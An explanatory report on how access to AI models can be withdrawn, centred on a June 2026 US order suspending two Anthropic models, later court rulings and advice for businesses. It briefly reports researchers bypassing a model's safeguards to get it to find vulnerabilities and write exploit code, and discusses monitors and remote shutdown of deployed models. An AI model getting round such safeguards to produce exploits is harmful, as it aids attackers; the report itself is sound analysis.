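Cutting off access to a hosted model means changing a setting. The customer's administrators can remove one role's permission, the cloud provider can suspend the account, and the developer can stop serving the model to one customer or to everybody. The host checks permissions on every request, so the change usually takes effect within seconds or minutes, though the model may finish an answer it has already started. Deleting a stolen key isn't always enough, because the thief may have used it to obtain temporary credentials that work for hours longer.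 The administrator has to block those credentials too.

An operator that rents out accelerators can shut them down in minutes, but the contract may require notice first. The customer normally has its own copy of the weights and can load it on another company's chips.

A developer that has sent encrypted weights to a customer can set its key broker to refuse the customer's next request for the key. A machine that already has the key keeps running the model until it restarts, which could be months later. The developer can shorten this wait by building a lease into the approved software. The software then has to request permission again at fixed intervals and erase the weights from memory if the broker refuses. With a 24-hour lease, a customer loses the model within a day of the decision, or after 12 hours on average. The software needs a clock that the machine's owner can't slow down. A broker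 failure lasting more than a day would also stop the model for every honest customer.

| Route | Who can end access | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The customer's administrators, the host or the developer | Seconds to minutes | Saved answers, and sessions nobody has blocked |
| Rented accelerators | The cloud operator | Minutes, after any notice period | The customer's copy of the weights |
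| Encrypted weights on the customer's machines | The developer, through the key broker | The next restart or lease renewal | A running model, an offline machine, any decrypted copy |

A government can order any of these companies to act if it has authority over that company. None of the methods works on a copy that someone has already decrypted and saved. If a site has no outside connection, a refusal takes effect only when somebody delivers it to the site. Developers have much tighter control of their own systems. OpenAI says it can stop a job's output there within 35 seconds of an order.

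### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. That Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government told it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mondaq (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and according to the Miami Herald, the government threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers and kept its other models running.

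The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says the less capable models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

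If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but the government has published no technical case to check that account against. Officials may also have had other reasons for acting. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, according to an official who spoke to Axios, they had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to hold back the release.

### Why Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality

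Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An ordinary account is linked to an email address, a payment card and a network address. A provider can estimate a user's location from the network address, but the order depended on citizenship and residence status. Blocking every connection from abroad would have shut out Americans in Paris while still admitting a French student in Boston.

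The definition was also awkward to apply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, plus organisations not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic would have needed to check people's immigration papers as well as their passports.

Business customers were even harder to screen, because a company's program calls the model with the company's key. Anthropic can't see which employee typed the question, or whether the request came from the company's own customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the restriction could affect internal tools, coding software and autonomous agents that pass requests to the model. Anthropic's statement describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and nobody could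 check the citizenship of that many people in 90 minutes. According to Mondaq, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect citizenship data. This might make a future order easier to apply selectively, but users would lose some privacy.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, for a few organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter avoided the nationality problem by approving named organisations and letting them decide which staff to include.

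Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 had been public for three days before users lost access for nearly three weeks. It returned to users worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own products, and Anthropic said Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

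### Was access an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China but had never used one this broadly.

The Commerce Department's legal case looks weak. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered Canadians and Germans. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology, but Commerce still had to show that answering a prompt "releases" the model to the user, who never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where giving a foreigner in the United States the source code counts as an export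 but giving them the finished program doesn't, even though an expert could reconstruct some of the code from it. Commerce could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers, but that better justifies stopping bulk copying than cutting off an individual user such as a Canadian lawyer. The old export category for model weights, which the government rescinded in November, wouldn't have settled the question, since customers of a hosted model don't receive weights.

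On June 23 Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Anthropic negotiated instead, and got its models back a week later.

### Government influence on later releases

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review, in which developers may show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but after June 12 developers had a strong reason to take part. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

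In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models, though a White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of the CNBC report). In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) writes that the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now need government approval. Both accounts could be accurate, because approving a list of users is a narrower power than approving a release.

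The administration completed its review framework in August but didn't publish it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* noted in mid-October that outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. That seems a fair description of its effect, because developers have reason to fear being treated as Anthropic was if they decline.

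*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that US open-weight models are exempt from the review. This is hard to justify on security grounds. The government can have a hosted model switched off if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall published weights, so early review is more useful for open models.

The government's testers are also poorly placed to provide technical grounds for a decision. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that their centre at the Commerce Department has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff now report informally to a White House office.

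### When the customer fears the developer

The Pentagon had the opposite worry, that Anthropic might interfere with a model the military relied on. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Later that year the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits.

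In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

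Once Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitor inside Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The model doesn't change by itself, and replacing it means training a new one, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use. A four-page Pentagon memo had argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, but the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed copy.

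Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, which were only contractual promises. Such promises can still restrict a customer. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Nothing in the software would stop a commander who skipped the call, but a department that honours its contracts would have reason to dislike the arrangement.

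### Two courts, two statutes

The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that the statute, which addresses sabotage by an adversary, did not cover Anthropic's conduct.

The designation also rested on a second statute, which a different court reviewed. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under that statute by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even if it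 didn't control deployed copies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two rulings conflict less over a remote off switch than their results suggest, because neither depends on Anthropic having one. They disagree over whether a supplier's influence before delivery is a security risk. The majority's reading is worryingly broad, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The law firm wonders whether a cloud provider that threatens to suspend service over unpaid bills would be a risk too. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on November 18. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

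A customer can also cut off its own access quickly. In the same dispute, the agency that runs the government's shared AI service suspended all Anthropic models on the day of the president's order, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude that day too. Replacing a model built into other systems takes much longer than blocking a chatbot, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to stop using Anthropic's models.

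### Who should hold this power

Developers have the best claim to decide about individual accounts because they see the warning signs, know what their model can do and can act within minutes. A company's power over what an elected government may lawfully do is harder to defend. The best defence is that the government can buy from another supplier, as the California court said the Pentagon was free to do. Labelling the supplier a security risk goes much further than buying elsewhere. Seventeen former national security officials argued in October that the label would discourage developers from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

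A cloud operator can cut a customer off from many developers' models at once. This is useful for stopping criminals, but it is devastating for a company flagged by mistake. Cloud operators also have their own interests. Amazon, for example, sells Claude, develops competing models and employs the researchers whose report led to the June order. Nothing public suggests bad faith, but it would be unwise to give a company in that position the final say over a rival's model.

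Only a government can bind every developer, and it may know things from intelligence that no company does. Some secrecy is also justified, because publishing a working bypass would help attackers. But the June order shows what can go wrong without a fixed procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. War on the Rocks goes further, calling for the kind of licensing body that the executive order disclaimed.

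A reasonable compromise would let the government issue an emergency order that lapses after two weeks unless it shows its evidence to a court or a technical panel. The June order would have reached that point on June 26. The panel would need a standard, and Anthropic has proposed scoring a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
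- How much effort does it take to use?
- How easy is it to find?

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first question if weaker models could do the same. Anthropic wrote the questions with its own case in mind, but they are sensible, and using them would at least have required the government to say what worried it.

### Firms and countries that depend on a model

Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies depended on it. The same order a year after release would have done far more damage. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* quotes Hamilton Mann of the Artificial Integrity Institute, who contrasts the order with ordinary export controls. A chipmaker knows in advance which countries it can't sell to and plans for that, but this order took away something customers had already built into their work.

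Solicitors Journal (2026) expected Brussels to see the order as vindicating its push for European AI. A few days earlier, the European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act so that access to important AI would not depend on foreign states. Britain has set up a fund for domestic AI companies. These measures will take years to produce anything like a frontier model, if they ever do.

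Chinese models are the quicker alternative, and War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable cut-off pushes users towards them. But Beijing can restrict them too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on October 16 Beijing proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of controlled exports, and required companies to register such exports immediately. A company that has already downloaded a Chinese model's weights can keep running them, but it may not get the next version.

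### The comparison with encryption

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from spreading by restricting its export. The attempt failed because encryption software became freely available around the world. The government opened a criminal investigation into the author of PGP, the best-known program, but people everywhere used it anyway. By then the rules were mainly hurting American companies.

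Solicitors Journal points out two differences from PGP: developers provide their best models as a service that they can switch off, and running such a model usually takes datacenter hardware. The June order took effect within hours, but no order could have cut off access to PGP that quickly. PGP is also a small program that runs on any home computer, which makes it much easier to pass around than a terabyte of weights.

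These differences matter less against the attackers governments fear most, since a hostile state has its own datacenters. They also shrink as open models improve. The best open models are about three months behind, so withdrawing a hosted model delays attackers by roughly that long, which can be enough time to fix the flaws they would have used it to find. The encryption rules failed because the government kept trying to restrict something people could already get elsewhere, and a permanent ban on a hosted model would eventually fail for the same reason.

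### Preparing for a cut-off

An insurer that uses a hosted model to summarise claims would first need to find everywhere it depends on that model, including inside software bought from others. Greenberg Traurig advises checking model names, aliases (names that may point to the newest version), automatic fallbacks, and vendors that might keep sending requests to a suspended model.

The insurer then needs a substitute. In June, customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, so a second model from the same developer would have been enough. The insurer would need a model from another developer, on another cloud, if the first developer closed the insurer's account or the government banned all of that developer's products from the insurer's federal contracts. The insurer should compare that model with its current one on a few hundred old claims beforehand, and check that its privacy rules and promises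 to clients allow the switch.

Stored open weights are the most dependable reserve, because nobody can withdraw them. Storing Kimi K3's weights costs about $36 a month at typical cloud storage prices. At Hyperstack's price of $64 an hour for 32 H100s, running the model for the 19 days from June 12 to July 1 would have cost about $29,000. Finding the chips would be harder than paying for them, because other customers who had lost access would be looking for them too, so the insurer should get its quota raised in advance.

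The main AI vendors' standard terms often excuse the vendor from providing the service if there is a government order, while the customer usually still has to pay, according to research by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London cited in Solicitors Journal. Small customers can rarely change these terms, but a large customer can ask for prompt notice, a lower fee if it has to use a weaker model, and the right to end the contract without penalty. It can also ask the vendor to find out which export rules apply and obtain any permits.

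Companies should store prompts, test cases and training data outside the vendor's account, since they may lose access to them if the account is suspended. A company with foreign staff should know who uses which model, and if an order comes, it should record when it stopped using the model and what it used instead. Companies should also block their main model for an afternoon every few months to see what breaks. The first drill will probably reveal a few tools that nobody had listed as depending on the model.
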